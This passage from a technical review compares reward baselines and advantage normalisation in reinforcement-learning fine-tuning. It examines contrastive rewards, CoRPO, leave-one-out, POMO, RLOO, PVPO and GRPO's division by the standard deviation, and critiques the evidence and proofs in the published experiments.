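The true gradient is +0.23. Clipping stops the update as intended with the middle baseline, but with either of the others it removes only the helpful term, and the policy moves back towards the bad response.

### Contrastive rewards

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, subtracted a fixed reference from the reward before running PPO. The fine-tuned starting model generated up to five responses to each prompt, and the reward model scored them. During training, the reward for each new response was its score minus the average of the stored scores for that prompt. PPO trained its value network as usual.

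They compared this with plain PPO on Llama 7B, using about 100 prompts for each of the first three tasks below. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as a tie. Three people then voted on the pairs GPT-4 had not decided, so the "human" results also include GPT-4's verdicts.

| Task | GPT-4: wins / losses against PPO | With human votes: wins / losses |
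|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | 21.7% / 10.7% | 32.4% / 14.7% |
| Helpfulness | 20.6% / 10.8% | 48.0% / 29.5% |
| Summaries | 39.0% / 12.0% | 59.0% / 31.0% |
| Safety alignment | 24.7% / 17.6% | 36.7% / 30.6% |

Some of the published numbers are unreliable. For helpfulness with human votes, the main results give 58.0% wins and 35.0% losses, which repeats another row, so the figures above come from the paper's test of different numbers of stored responses. The human vote percentages for summaries, including ties, add up to 103%. Still, with 100 prompts, the leads on the first three tasks are two to three standard errors from zero, so some improvement over this version of PPO is likely. Averaging also mattered. With one stored response instead of five, the lead was only about 3 points on both helpfulness and summaries.

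Shen, Zhang and colleagues explain the gains with a theorem for rewards of 0 or 1. If c₀ and c₁ are the reward model's error rates on bad and good responses, the theorem says that the average contrastive reward is

(1 − c₀ − c₁) · P(the two rewards differ) · (2 · P(the response is truly good) − 1).

They conclude that the method gives less weight to prompts on which the reward model is unreliable, and to difficult prompts.

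The formula is not generally correct. Suppose the reward model makes no errors, and the policy's responses are good 50% of the time and the stored ones 20%. The average difference is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, but the formula gives 0. The proof assumes the two rewards are as likely to match when the new response is good as when it is bad. With an error-free reward model and independent responses, this holds only if exactly half of the stored responses are good.

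Subtracting a constant from a prompt's rewards leaves its exact gradient unchanged, so even a correct formula for the average advantage would not measure how much the prompt counts. Reward errors that depend only on whether the response is good shrink the gradient by the factor 1 − c₀ − c₁, with or without the subtraction. In the experiments, contrastive rewards helped most on prompts where the starting model had scored poorly, which contradicts the claim about difficulty.

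Other parts of PPO could explain the gains:

- **The value network.** If it predicted every prompt's level perfectly, it would cancel the subtraction. A real network makes errors, and subtracting the stored average leaves it less to learn. An error in the level can give all samples for a prompt the same sign, which also makes clipping misfire. Prompts with unusually low rewards may suffer most from such errors, which would fit the larger gains there.
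- **Reward scaling.** The standard implementation divided rewards by their running standard deviation, and Shen, Zhang and colleagues found that dropping this step improved training. If the plain PPO runs kept it, part of the gain has nothing to do with reference responses.
- **The replacement scale.** The contrastive runs multiplied the reward by the running average of the original rewards divided by that of the contrastive ones. Early in training, the policy still resembles the starting model, so the denominator is near zero and the factor can be very large. If it is 20 and does not apply to the KL penalty, the penalty is effectively 20 times weaker. The factor also depends on the overall level of the original rewards, which the subtraction was supposed to remove.

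Running plain PPO with the same scale factors would distinguish between these explanations. In RLOO or GRPO, subtracting the stored average would have no effect, because it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's average.

### Should the best wrong answer get a positive advantage?

A group baseline compares each response only with the others in its group. Garg, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CoRPO* that it can therefore reinforce wrong answers when rewards have several levels. They trained Qwen3-8B to judge which of two solutions to a problem was correct. Correct judgments earned 1 or 0.5, and wrong ones −1 or −2. In one example, a wrong judgment scored −1 in a group whose mean was −1.125, so its advantage was +0.125. In a batch from early in GRPO training, 18% of responses were wrong but had positive advantages.

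The proposed remedy sets the baseline to the larger of the group mean and a fixed correctness threshold, here 0. This gives the wrong judgment an advantage of −1. Once the group mean exceeds 0, the method is the same as GRPO, and correct answers are compared with one another.

| Training and test tasks | GRPO, average accuracy | CoRPO, average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and tested on coding | 67.1% | 65.5% |
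| Trained on coding, tested on mathematics | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| Trained and tested on mathematics | 63.0% | 61.5% |
| Trained on mathematics, tested on coding | 47.0% | 47.2% |

CoRPO was worse on the kind of task it had trained on and slightly better on the other kind. The test sets contained only 196 coding and 157 mathematics problems, so the evidence for better generalization is weak.

The threshold also cannot remove the incentive that Garg and colleagues object to, because that incentive is part of the expected reward. If a policy scores −1 on seven-eighths of its responses and −2 on the rest, making the −1 responses more common raises its expected reward. Training with any unbiased baseline therefore reinforces them on average. With a baseline of 0, training pushes down the probability of every sampled response, but it gives −2 responses twice the weight of −1 responses. To remove the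 incentive, developers would have to give all wrong answers the same reward.

Practitioners may want to reinforce the best of several wrong answers. When every sample is wrong, the difference between a nearly correct program and a useless one is the only information in the group, and learning from it may be how the policy reaches its first correct answer. The objection to reinforcing wrong answers doesn't apply to reward models trained from comparisons, since a score of zero from these models does not mean "correct".

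The threshold can still change the path of training. On hard prompts it acts as a high baseline, which pushes probability away from the sampled answers and towards others, as in the bandit experiments. This could preserve variety. Garg and colleagues took only one step per batch, so reused samples cannot explain their results.

CoRPO changes the expected gradient slightly because its baseline includes the response's own reward. Applying the threshold to the leave-one-out average would avoid this and still give every wrong answer a negative advantage. Discarding groups with identical rewards has a larger effect. Those groups contribute nothing under GRPO, but under CoRPO an all-wrong group would have lowered the probability of its wrong answers. With rewards of 1 and −1, groups of eight and a pass rate of 1%, CoRPO's expected gradient after discarding these groups is about 1.07 · ∇p, compared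 with 1.75 · ∇p for the group mean.

CoRPO therefore gives very hard prompts less weight in this setup, which may help explain its slow start on them. Midway through training on coding, the model trained with CoRPO judged 75.6% of hard coding problems correctly at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 87.0% for the model trained with GRPO. By the end, CoRPO's share had risen to 80.9% and GRPO's had fallen to 81.7%.

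## What do direct comparisons of fixed and sampled baselines show?

A clean test would train two copies of a policy with the same computation and number of responses per prompt, and change only the baseline subtracted from each reward. Few published experiments come close. Group methods usually train on more responses per prompt than methods with a single reference, which reduces noise whatever the baseline is. If the size of the score function is independent of reward and the true gradient is small, RLOO with groups of four has a third as much noise per prompt as training on one response with a perfect baseline. Better results from a group method are therefore weak evidence about the baseline unless both methods train on the same number of responses per prompt.

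### Captioning with equal sample counts

*A Better Variant of Self-Critical Sequence Training* (Luo, 2020) comes closest to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of baseline. Luo trained image-captioning networks on MSCOCO with the CIDEr score as the reward. One baseline was the greedy caption's score, as in self-critical training, and the other was the leave-one-out average. With either baseline, the network sampled five captions per image and trained on all five. The greedy baseline used slightly more computation because it required a sixth caption.

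| Network | CIDEr, greedy baseline | CIDEr, leave-one-out baseline |
|---|---|---|
| FC | 104.5 | 105.3 |
| Att2in | 117.4 | 119.5 |
| UpDown | 122.7 | 123.9 |
| Transformer | 126.6 | 129.6 |

Luo then repeated the UpDown comparison with a larger batch and longer training. He trained each of five separately pretrained networks further, once with each baseline. Leave-one-out scored higher in all five pairs, by 0.2 to 0.8 points, and averaged 127.9 against 127.3. The standard error of that difference is about 0.1, so the small advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

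Luo concludes that longer training or a larger batch cannot close the gap, but the gap shrank from 1.2 points to 0.6. We'd expect this if leave-one-out helps by reducing noise, since a larger batch averages out noise with either baseline.

Luo also measured gradient noise after each epoch by running the saved network through the training set, calculating the variance of each parameter's gradient across batches, and averaging over parameters. The variance was always lower with the leave-one-out baseline. This measure includes differences between images, and the two networks had presumably diverged during training, so it does not completely isolate the baseline's effect.

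A third version used the score of one separately drawn random caption as the baseline. It reached 122.1 on UpDown, below the greedy baseline's 122.7. Under the same assumptions as before, the noise per trained caption is 2σ²F with one random reference, (σ² + d²)F with the greedy caption, and 1.25σ²F with leave-one-out in groups of five. If noise determined the ranking, then d, the typical distance of the greedy caption's score from the average, was between 0.5σ and σ. However, the greedy baseline's 0.6-point lead over the random caption could be chance, because its scores varied by the same amount across the five pretrained networks.

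Liang (2025), in *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning*, reported CIDEr scores on MSCOCO of 97.6 for self-critical training and 100.0 for full GRPO. The two methods differed in much more than the baseline. Self-critical training used one sampled caption per image and 20 passes through the data, while GRPO used five captions and 5 passes. The totals are similar, at 20 and 25 trained captions per image, but Liang also set GRPO's "update step" to 20, which probably means many more parameter updates. Liang reported that self-critical training occasionally collapsed and GRPO did not, but only GRPO had clipping and a KL penalty, so its stability may not be due to the group baseline.

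### Routing problems

Researchers have also compared these baselines on routing problems, where a network builds a tour one stop at a time, much as a language model writes a response. The reward is the negative of the tour's length.

In *Attention, Learn to Solve Routing Problems!*, Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2018) used the greedy tour of a frozen copy of the policy as the reference. After each epoch, they compared the current policy with the frozen copy on 10,000 separate problems. They replaced the copy only if the current policy was significantly better, so the reference lagged behind the policy but was unlikely to get worse. The extra tour added about 25% to the computation instead of the expected 50%, because the frozen copy needs no gradients and can process larger batches.

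Kwon, Choo and colleagues (2020), in *POMO*, replaced this reference with a group mean. For a travelling salesman problem with 100 cities, POMO generates 100 tours, forces each to start in a different city, and subtracts their average reward. Any city can begin an optimal tour, so the forced starts add variety without excluding the best solution. Kwon and colleagues tested the same network architecture after both kinds of training, using one greedy tour per problem:

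| Problem | Excess length, frozen greedy baseline | Excess length, POMO |
|---|---|---|
| Salesman, 20 cities | 0.19% | 0.12% |
| Salesman, 50 cities | 1.21% | 0.64% |
| Salesman, 100 cities | 3.51% | 1.07% |
| Vehicle routing, 100 customers | 6.72% | 3.00% |

The traveling salesman figures are relative to the optimal solution, and the vehicle-routing figures are relative to a strong conventional solver's solution. In vehicle routing, each vehicle has a limited capacity and must return to a depot.

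An epoch on 100 cities took nearly the same time with both methods, 7 minutes for POMO and 6 for the greedy baseline, because a GPU can generate many tours in parallel. But POMO trained on 100 tours per problem and the greedy baseline on one. By the noise formula, that difference alone could reduce the noise per problem about 99-fold. Unlike the greedy baseline, POMO also forced the starting cities.

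Kwon and colleagues argue that the shared baseline matters most. They say that when the reference comes from a nearly identical network, the policy and the reference may get stuck in the same poor strategy, whereas 100 different tours keep competing with one another. To test this, one could train on all 100 tours per problem with each baseline, using the greedy tour from the same starting city as the reference for each tour in the greedy version. Their published comparison uses only one tour per problem with the greedy baseline.

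In their 2020 follow-up on 20-city problems, Kool and colleagues trained each method on 512 tours per batch, using either one tour for each of 512 problems or four tours for each of 128. The greedy baseline needed an extra tour for every problem on top of these. Sampling without replacement learned faster per step than either the greedy baseline or ordinary leave-one-out. The methods with four tours per problem also needed fewer distinct problems, partly because they trained on four times as many tours for each one.

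Sepúlveda and Ruz (2026), in *Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization*, compared the two baselines in a shared code library, RL4CO, with only four tours per problem for POMO. Both methods made the same number of updates and saw the same number of problems. These are the average tour lengths after 100 epochs, over two runs:

| Problem | Frozen greedy baseline, one tour | POMO, four tours |
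|---|---|---|
| Salesman, 50 cities | 5.89 | 5.90 |
| Salesman, 100 cities | 9.79 | 8.48 |
| Vehicle routing, 50 customers | 11.25 | 11.23 |
| Vehicle routing, 100 customers | 17.15 | 16.91 |

Except on the 100-city problem, POMO's advantage was at most 1.4%, even with four times as many trained tours. After 800 epochs, its advantage on the larger vehicle-routing problem was 0.5%.

On 100-city problems, training with the greedy baseline collapsed. During the first epoch, RL4CO mixed the greedy baseline with a moving average of past rewards, and the policy's tour length fell from about 52 to 9.8. When training switched to the greedy baseline alone, the length returned to about 52 and never recovered, even over 800 epochs. Sepúlveda and Ruz call this a structural weakness, in which a poor policy produces a poor baseline, which makes the policy worse.

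This explanation is doubtful. Kwon and colleagues trained the same kind of network on 100 cities with a frozen greedy baseline and reached an average length of 8.03, so the collapse must depend on the settings. Under the original replacement rule, a policy that has got worse also can't replace the frozen copy. If RL4CO follows that rule, the baseline stayed near 9.8 while the policy's tours grew to 52, which would give every tour an advantage of about −42. Training would then lower the probability of every tour the policy sampled.

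GRPO, also with four tours per problem, had the shortest tours on all four problems after 100 epochs, including a length of 8.20 on 100 cities. But it made about eight times as many updates as POMO. With the same number of updates, POMO reached 8.07, although it trained on eight times as many problems.

### RLOO's first results on language models

When Ahmadian and colleagues introduced RLOO to language models in 2024, they compared it with PPO and with REINFORCE using a moving average of past rewards as the baseline. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and to give helpful and harmless answers in dialogue. GPT-4 then compared the outputs with existing summaries and answers on 1,000 test prompts:

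| Method | Win rate, summaries (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Pythia) | Win rate, dialogue (Llama) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, k = 4 | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, k = 2 | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE, moving average | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |

With two responses per prompt, RLOO beat the moving-average baseline by 3.5 to 9.7 points. But it also trained on twice as many responses, so the gain could come from its baseline, the extra responses, or both.

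Increasing k from 2 to 4 raised RLOO's average win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%, and it lowered the win rate on dialogue with Pythia. According to the noise formula, this increase should cut the noise per prompt to a third. Gradient noise therefore probably did not limit these runs once each prompt had two responses.

The large gap to PPO is weak evidence of how PPO generally performs. On dialogue with Llama, PPO won only 32.0% of comparisons and had apparently learned to give very short answers. Its responses averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with k = 4. In the ReMax experiments, PPO reached rewards comparable to those reached with a greedy baseline.

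### ReMax, RLOO and GRPO side by side

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE++*, compared four methods that need no value network. They started from a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B model and used 20,000 prompts and a Bradley–Terry reward model trained on about 700,000 preference pairs. Their own method, REINFORCE++, needs only one response per prompt. It subtracts the average over the whole batch and divides by the batch's standard deviation. They tested all four methods on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests on which a language model judges the answers:

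| Method | Responses generated per prompt | Responses trained on per prompt | Arena-Hard score | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReMax | 2 | 1 | 45.1 | 805 |
| RLOO | 4 | 4 | 44.6 | 866 |
| GRPO | 4 | 4 | 46.8 | 860 |
| REINFORCE++ | 1 | 1 | 46.7 | 832 |

ReMax scored 0.5 points higher than RLOO on Arena-Hard with a quarter as many trained responses per prompt. We can't conclude much from this, because GRPO and RLOO differ by 2.2 points even though their baselines are equivalent up to a constant factor. Whatever caused that difference, whether GRPO's division by the standard deviation, another setting or chance, could easily have caused a difference of 0.5. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts, so each score has a standard error of around 2 points.

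The ranking also changes between studies. RLOO came first of these three in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

Hu and colleagues conclude that general tasks do not need several responses per prompt. Their table supports this to some extent, since REINFORCE++ matched GRPO with one response per prompt instead of four. A batch average is a poor estimate of any one prompt's value. However, a batch of 1,024 responses covers 1,024 prompts with one response each, compared with 256 prompts with four each, and the greater variety of prompts may make up for the noisier baseline.

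They also compared GRPO with REINFORCE++ on reasoning tasks, this time with several responses per prompt for both:

| Training and test problems | GRPO | REINFORCE++ |
|---|---|---|
| Logic puzzles, average accuracy | 55.7% | 62.1% |
| Trained on MATH, tested on MATH-500 | 73.0% | 72.0% |
| Trained on 30 competition problems, tested on the same ones | 95.0% | 71.0% |
| The same models, tested on the next year's problems | 0.0% | 2.5% |

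REINFORCE++ replaces both the group mean and the group standard deviation with those of the batch, so we can't tell from these results which change mattered. Another variant keeps the group mean as its baseline but still divides by the batch standard deviation. On five sets of competition problems where the model could use Python tools, it averaged 24.1%, compared with 22.6% for GRPO. Both methods subtract the group mean, so the baseline cannot explain that gain.

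### PVPO: a stored average from a frozen model

Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *PVPO*, tested a fixed baseline directly against GRPO on language models. Before training, a frozen reference policy generates M responses to each prompt. The average of their rewards is the baseline:

A_i = r_i − (1/M) · Σ r_j^ref.

Feng and colleagues refreshed the stored averages every 500 steps. Their runs lasted 1,000 steps, so they refreshed the averages about once, halfway through. PVPO keeps GRPO's clipping and KL penalty but does not divide by the group's standard deviation.

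They trained Qwen2.5 models on two kinds of task. In the first, the model answered questions that required several Wikipedia searches, using one of two existing search systems, ReSearch or DynaSearcher. Training used 20,000 questions from the MuSiQue dataset, with five responses per question and M = 5. In the second task, the model solved mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem and M = 16.

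| Task and model | Average accuracy, GRPO | Average accuracy, PVPO |
|---|---|---|
| Search with ReSearch, 7B | 48.6% | 54.4% |
| Search with DynaSearcher, 7B | 56.8% | 61.0% |
| Mathematics, 7B | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| Mathematics, 14B | 43.0% | 45.6% |

On mathematics, PVPO also beat DAPO, which reached 39.9% and 44.4%, and GSPO, which reached 40.0% and 44.7%.

#### The baseline and the data filtering

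PVPO also changes the training data. Feng and colleagues used the stored responses to measure how often the frozen model solved each problem, and removed the problems it always solved. When it never solved a problem, they used a much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, to attempt it. If that model succeeded, its answer replaced one of the policy's own responses during training. Problems that the frozen model either always or never solved made up 40% to 60% of the total.

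The larger model's answers work much like demonstrations. The stored average on these problems is 0, so a correct answer with a reward of 1 has an advantage of 1, and a wrong answer has an advantage of 0. Until the next refresh, training reinforces the correct answer without penalizing the policy's failed attempts.

An ablation with DynaSearcher separates the baseline from the filtering and demonstrations. The second column of results comes from a language model that judged whether each answer matched the reference answer:

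| Method | Average accuracy | Average judged by a language model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 56.8% | 64.0% |
| With the stored baseline | 58.3% | 66.7% |
| With filtering and demonstrations too | 61.0% | 69.6% |

The stored baseline accounts for about a third of the gain in accuracy (1.5 of 4.2 points) and about half of the gain measured by the judge. This may overstate its effect, since the same step apparently also removed the division by the standard deviation. The 1.5-point difference is also small compared with the sampling error. Bamboogle, one of the four test sets, has only 125 questions but counts for a quarter of the average, which alone gives each method's average accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 points.

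Feng and colleagues do not report a similar ablation for mathematics. They found that PVPO reached the target accuracy in 500 steps, compared with 1,000 for GRPO. But they also credit the filtering with making training 1.7 to 2.5 times faster, which would be enough to explain the difference.

#### Is the stored baseline less noisy?

Feng and colleagues attribute PVPO's gains to a more stable baseline, citing the lower variance of its advantages compared with GRPO's. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives its advantages a variance of about 1 in every group with unequal rewards. Without that division, rewards between 0 and 1 would give a variance of at most 0.25 within a group. PVPO's advantages would therefore vary less even if its baseline were no better.

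The noise formulas allow a fairer comparison. Under the same assumptions as before, and if the policy still performs exactly like the frozen model, PVPO's noise per trained response is σ²F · (1 + 1/M), and RLOO's is σ²F · k/(k−1). With M = k = 5, as in the search experiments, these are 1.20σ²F and 1.25σ²F. With M = k = 16, as in mathematics, they are 1.06σ²F and 1.07σ²F. GRPO's group mean has the same relative noise as RLOO's baseline. PVPO's baseline therefore has only a slight advantage at the start, which it loses as the policy improves. With groups of five and a pass rate near 50%, a change of 11 percentage points since the last refresh is enough to erase this advantage. In the search experiments, average test accuracy rose from 31.1% before training to 56.8% after GRPO, so PVPO's baseline was probably noisier for much of the run.

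If the 1.5-point gain is real, something other than lower noise probably caused it. One cause could be that a stored average makes most advantages positive once it lags behind current rewards. Another could be that groups with identical rewards still contribute to the update.

A stored average should help most when the policy generates very few responses. With groups of two, RLOO's noise is 2σ²F, while PVPO's is still 1.20σ²F until the policy changes. Feng and colleagues ran PVPO with two responses per question and reached 55.0%, but they compared it with GRPO at five responses, which reached 56.8%. A run of GRPO or RLOO with two responses would show how much of PVPO's performance comes from the stored baseline.

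They also report that this run used less than 40% of the resources GRPO did. They estimate this by multiplying the number of responses per question by the average number of tool calls, which gives 4.3 for PVPO and 11.7 for GRPO. This estimate leaves out the stored responses, and generating five for each of 20,000 questions takes 100,000 responses. If the stated batch size of 8 counts questions, training for 1,000 steps takes 16,000 responses with groups of two and 40,000 with groups of five. Storing responses would save resources overall only if developers used them for many training runs or generated them just for the questions used in training.

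Other settings had larger effects than the baseline. Removing the KL penalty from PVPO with ReSearch raised accuracy from 54.4% to 58.8%, nearly three times the gain from the stored baseline with DynaSearcher, but also raised tool calls per question from 3.0 to 8.1. To isolate the baseline's effect on language models, researchers would need to repeat Luo's design, with the same prompts, group size, KL penalty and treatment of the standard deviation for both baselines, and with enough runs to detect a difference of about one point.

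## What does dividing by the group's standard deviation change?

RLOO stops after subtracting a baseline. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), GRPO also divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

A_i = (r_i − r̄) / σ̂, with σ̂ = √[(1/k) · Σ (r_j − r̄)²].

σ̂ is the standard deviation of the rewards in one sampled group, while σ is the true standard deviation of the policy's rewards on the prompt. Implementations usually add a tiny constant to σ̂ so that a group with equal rewards gets advantages of zero instead of a division by zero. Some divide by k − 1 instead of k inside the square root. If the group size is fixed, this only rescales all advantages by a constant.

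Hou (2026), in *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, points out that these advantages stay the same if every reward r in a group becomes a·r + b, for any positive a. The subtraction removes b, and the division removes a. In the running example, prompts A and B therefore become indistinguishable:

| | Deviations from the group mean | σ̂ | GRPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | −0.2, 0, 0.2, 0 | 0.14 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |
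| Prompt B | −2, 0, 2, 0 | 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 1.41, 0 |

Subtracting the per-prompt offset discards no information about raters' preferences, but dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the reward gaps, which shows how strong those preferences are. Raters should prefer the best sample to the worst about 60% of the time on prompt A and about 98% on prompt B, yet GRPO pushes equally hard on both prompts.

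The division could still be reasonable if raters are less consistent on some prompts than on others. Reward is measured in units of the raters' noise, so a gap of 0.4 may reflect either a small difference in quality or a large one that raters disagree about, and we can't tell which from the reward alone.

The division also changes how far the policy can move from the reference policy. GRPO's penalty for moving away, β · D, is a separate term in the loss, so the average update in large groups is

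∇V/σ − β · ∇D = (1/σ) · (∇V − βσ · ∇D).

The effective strength of the penalty is thus βσ, which is ten times weaker on prompt A than on prompt B. The policy can drift furthest on prompts where the reward model's scores vary least between responses.

### Pass/fail rewards in large groups

With rewards of 0 or 1, σ is √(p(1−p)), where p is the pass rate. In a very large group, σ̂ is almost exactly σ, so the average update is

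∇p / √(p(1−p)) = ∇(2 · arcsin √p).

The equality follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of 2 · arcsin √p with respect to p is 1/√(p(1−p)). RLOO raises the average pass rate over prompts, whereas GRPO with large groups raises the average of 2 · arcsin √p. Bay and Yearick credit this result to Christos Thrampoulidis and colleagues.

A small improvement in the pass rate has a weight of 4.6 at p = 0.05, compared with 2 at p = 0.5. With these weights, raising a pass rate from 1% to 5% counts as much as raising one from 50% to 62%. The weights are symmetric around p = 0.5, so going from 95% to 99% also counts the same.

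The average pass rate and the average of 2 · arcsin √p, where p is the pass rate on one problem, are both highest when the policy solves every problem. But an update that raises the pass rate on one problem and lowers it on another can increase one average and decrease the other. For example, if one pass rate rises from 5% to 6% and another falls from 50% to 48%, the average pass rate falls, but the average of 2 · arcsin √p rises.

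Statisticians have long used the arcsine function to make the noise in a measured proportion independent of the proportion itself, and it does something similar here. If score size is independent of reward and the true gradient is small, a prompt's noise per trained response is about σ²F before the division and about F after it. Prompts with equal F then add about the same amount of noise to the batch.

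### Groups of realistic size

Training uses groups of perhaps 8 or 16 responses, and σ̂ varies from group to group. If c of the k responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of √((k−c)/c) and each incorrect one has −√(c/(k−c)). When only one of eight responses is correct, its advantage is 2.65 and each incorrect response has an advantage of −0.38.

Bay and Yearick show that the update from such a group is exactly

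σ̂ · (s̄₊ − s̄₋), with σ̂ = √(c(k−c)) / k,

where s̄₊ and s̄₋ are the average score functions of the correct and incorrect responses. Without the division, the factor in front is σ̂² instead of σ̂. GRPO therefore doesn't usually make the update on a hard prompt larger than the update on a medium one. It makes the difference smaller. For groups of eight, the factor for one correct response is 66% of the factor for four correct responses with the division, and 44% without it.

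To get the average update, we can use the fact that s̄₊ − s̄₋ averages ∇p / (p(1−p)) in mixed groups, whatever c is. The expected update is then w · ∇p, where

w = E[σ̂] / (p(1−p)),

and uniform groups count as σ̂ = 0. This gives the following weights:

| Group size k | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | Ratio | Limit as p approaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.62 | 1.71 | 1.06 | 1.73 |
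| 8 | 1.86 | 2.47 | 1.33 | 2.65 |
| 16 | 1.93 | 3.27 | 1.69 | 3.87 |
| 64 | 1.98 | 4.34 | 2.19 | 7.94 |
| Very large | 2.00 | 4.59 | 2.29 | No limit |

With groups of two, the division doubles the update on every prompt. With groups of three, it also scales every prompt's update equally, but by a different factor. This is because σ̂ has only one possible value in a mixed group of either size. For larger groups, the weight approaches √(k−1) on very hard prompts, because almost every mixed group contains only one success.

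Increasing the group size thus changes what GRPO optimizes, as well as how noisy the updates are. At k = 8, a prompt with a 5% pass rate has only a third more weight than one with a 50% pass rate. At k = 64, the group size in DeepSeekMath, it has more than twice the weight.

Bay and Yearick estimated the effect on Big-Math using Llama-3.1-8B's pass rates, and counted problems with pass rates below 10% or above 90% as extreme. In the large-group limit, dividing by the standard deviation raises the extreme problems' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3% to 17.0%.

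Yang and colleagues have revised their paper on biased advantages to cover standardized advantages too. They prove that in mixed groups, correct responses to hard prompts get a lower advantage on average than the ideal √((1−p)/p). At p = 0.1 and k = 8, the ideal is 3 and the average is 2.09. The same 30% shortfall lowers the prompt's weight from 3.33 in the large-group limit to 2.33, so GRPO still gives hard prompts extra weight, but less of it.

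### Graded rewards

Dividing by the group's standard deviation gives prompts different weights and makes each response's advantage depend on a divisor that the response itself has influenced. With rewards of 0 or 1, the second effect changes only the size of w, so each prompt's expected update still points along ∇p. Both effects are more complicated with graded rewards.

In large groups, the average update for a prompt is ∇V/σ, where V is the prompt's average reward and σ is the standard deviation of its rewards. For 0/1 rewards, σ is a function of V, so the update is the gradient of some function of V. With graded rewards, two policies can have the same V but different σ, so σ is not a function of V, and in general no function has ∇V/σ as its gradient. GRPO still pushes each prompt's average reward in the right direction, but the combined updates do not follow the gradient of any fixed objective.

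In small groups, even the direction of the update on a single prompt can be wrong. With two responses, the better one gets +1 and the worse one gets −1 unless they tie, regardless of how much their rewards differ.

Suppose the policy chooses between two styles of answer with equal probability. A safe answer always scores 0.5. A risky answer scores 0.6 in 80% of cases and −5 in the other 20%, for an average of −0.52. RLOO makes the safe style more likely on average. GRPO with groups of two makes the risky style more likely, because a risky answer scores higher than a safe one in 80% of direct comparisons.

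Larger groups do not fix this immediately. A score of −5 makes σ̂ large, which shrinks the advantages in the groups that contain evidence of the danger. In groups without such a score, the division scales the difference of 0.1 up to advantages with a standard deviation of 1. In this example, groups of eight still favour the risky style on average, while groups of 16 favour the safe one.

### The difficulty-bias objection

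*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* says the division causes a "question-level difficulty bias", in which questions that are too easy or too hard get more weight because their rewards vary less. It notes that reinforcement learning commonly normalizes advantages over a whole batch, which gives every question the same divisor.

This is a bias relative to the average pass rate, and whether it is harmful depends on whether the average pass rate is the right objective. A developer might reasonably value progress on hard problems more. But the arcsine objective is an odd way to express that preference, because it gives the same extra weight to problems that the policy almost always solves. Dividing by the group mean instead would give a weight of 1/p for large groups, which is the gradient of log p and favours only hard problems.

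Dr. GRPO, the paper's variant without the division by standard deviation, also drops the division by response length, so its experiments do not isolate the effect of removing the first. Dr. GRPO kept reasoning performance while using fewer tokens, but the paper attributes the growing length of incorrect responses to the division by response length.

Another objection, raised in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, is that dividing by a small standard deviation can make gradients unstable. The advantages themselves cannot become very large, because no standardized value in a group of k can exceed √(k−1), which is about 2.65 for a group of eight. But the division can give a trivial reward difference the same advantage as an important one.

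### The division as a step size

In *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026) defend the division as a way to choose a suitable step length for each prompt. A gradient predicts the effect of a step well only if the gradient stays roughly constant over that step. Steps therefore have to be short where the objective curves sharply and can be longer where it curves little.

Their analysis uses a simplified policy in which a response's probability is proportional to the exponential of a linear function of the parameters, and each question has exactly one correct response. If X bounds the size of the features in that function, the curvature of the pass rate is at most

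4 · X² · p(1−p).

Pass rates near 0 or 1 therefore have little curvature. The curvature can increase during the step, however, so this bound alone doesn't justify dividing by p(1−p). Ge and colleagues bound the curvature within a distance of √(p(1−p))/X by 2.5 · X² · √(p(1−p)), which justifies a step proportional to 1/√(p(1−p)), the factor GRPO uses.

They then compare guarantees on how small the gradient must become within a given number of steps. GRPO's bound is the undivided update's bound multiplied by 2.5 times the average reward spread during training. It is the lower of the two when that average is below 0.4, which is the spread at pass rates of 20% and 80%. In their training runs, the multiplier ended between 0.28 and 0.47. Because these are upper bounds, a lower one does not prove that training is faster.

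The first version of this guarantee also assumes exact gradients and prompts whose gradients are orthogonal, so that learning one prompt has no effect on any other. The difficulty-bias objection is much weaker under this assumption, because if prompts never compete, their weights change only how quickly the policy learns each one. In the training runs, gradients for different prompts were nearly orthogonal at the start but became less so as training went on. The guarantee therefore fits early training better, and the objection applies more as training continues.

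Ge and colleagues also propose IS-GRPO, a version that works without orthogonal gradients. It selects each question with probability proportional to the standard deviation of its rewards, then divides the question's update by that standard deviation. Questions whose rewards vary little are therefore selected less often but get larger updates. These two effects cancel, so the average update points along the gradient of the unweighted average pass rate.

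Bay and Yearick's simulation isolates the step-size effect by giving each of 6,000 simulated prompts its own single parameter, so that the prompts could not compete. After 150 steps with groups of eight, the average pass rate on the hardest quarter of prompts was 99% with GRPO and 88% with Dr. GRPO. But if both used the same learning rate, GRPO's expected steps were 2.1 to 3.0 times as long on every prompt, so a higher learning rate for Dr. GRPO might have closed much of the gap.

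### Noisy rewards and small spreads

Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *RAGEN-2*, argue that the division amplifies noise on prompts with little reward variation. Suppose each reward is the response's true average reward plus a random error with variance v. They prove that the variance of GRPO's gradient estimate is then at least

(1/k) · (v / σ²) · F.

This floor rises as σ² falls. If rewards contain no random error, it is zero and the result has no content.

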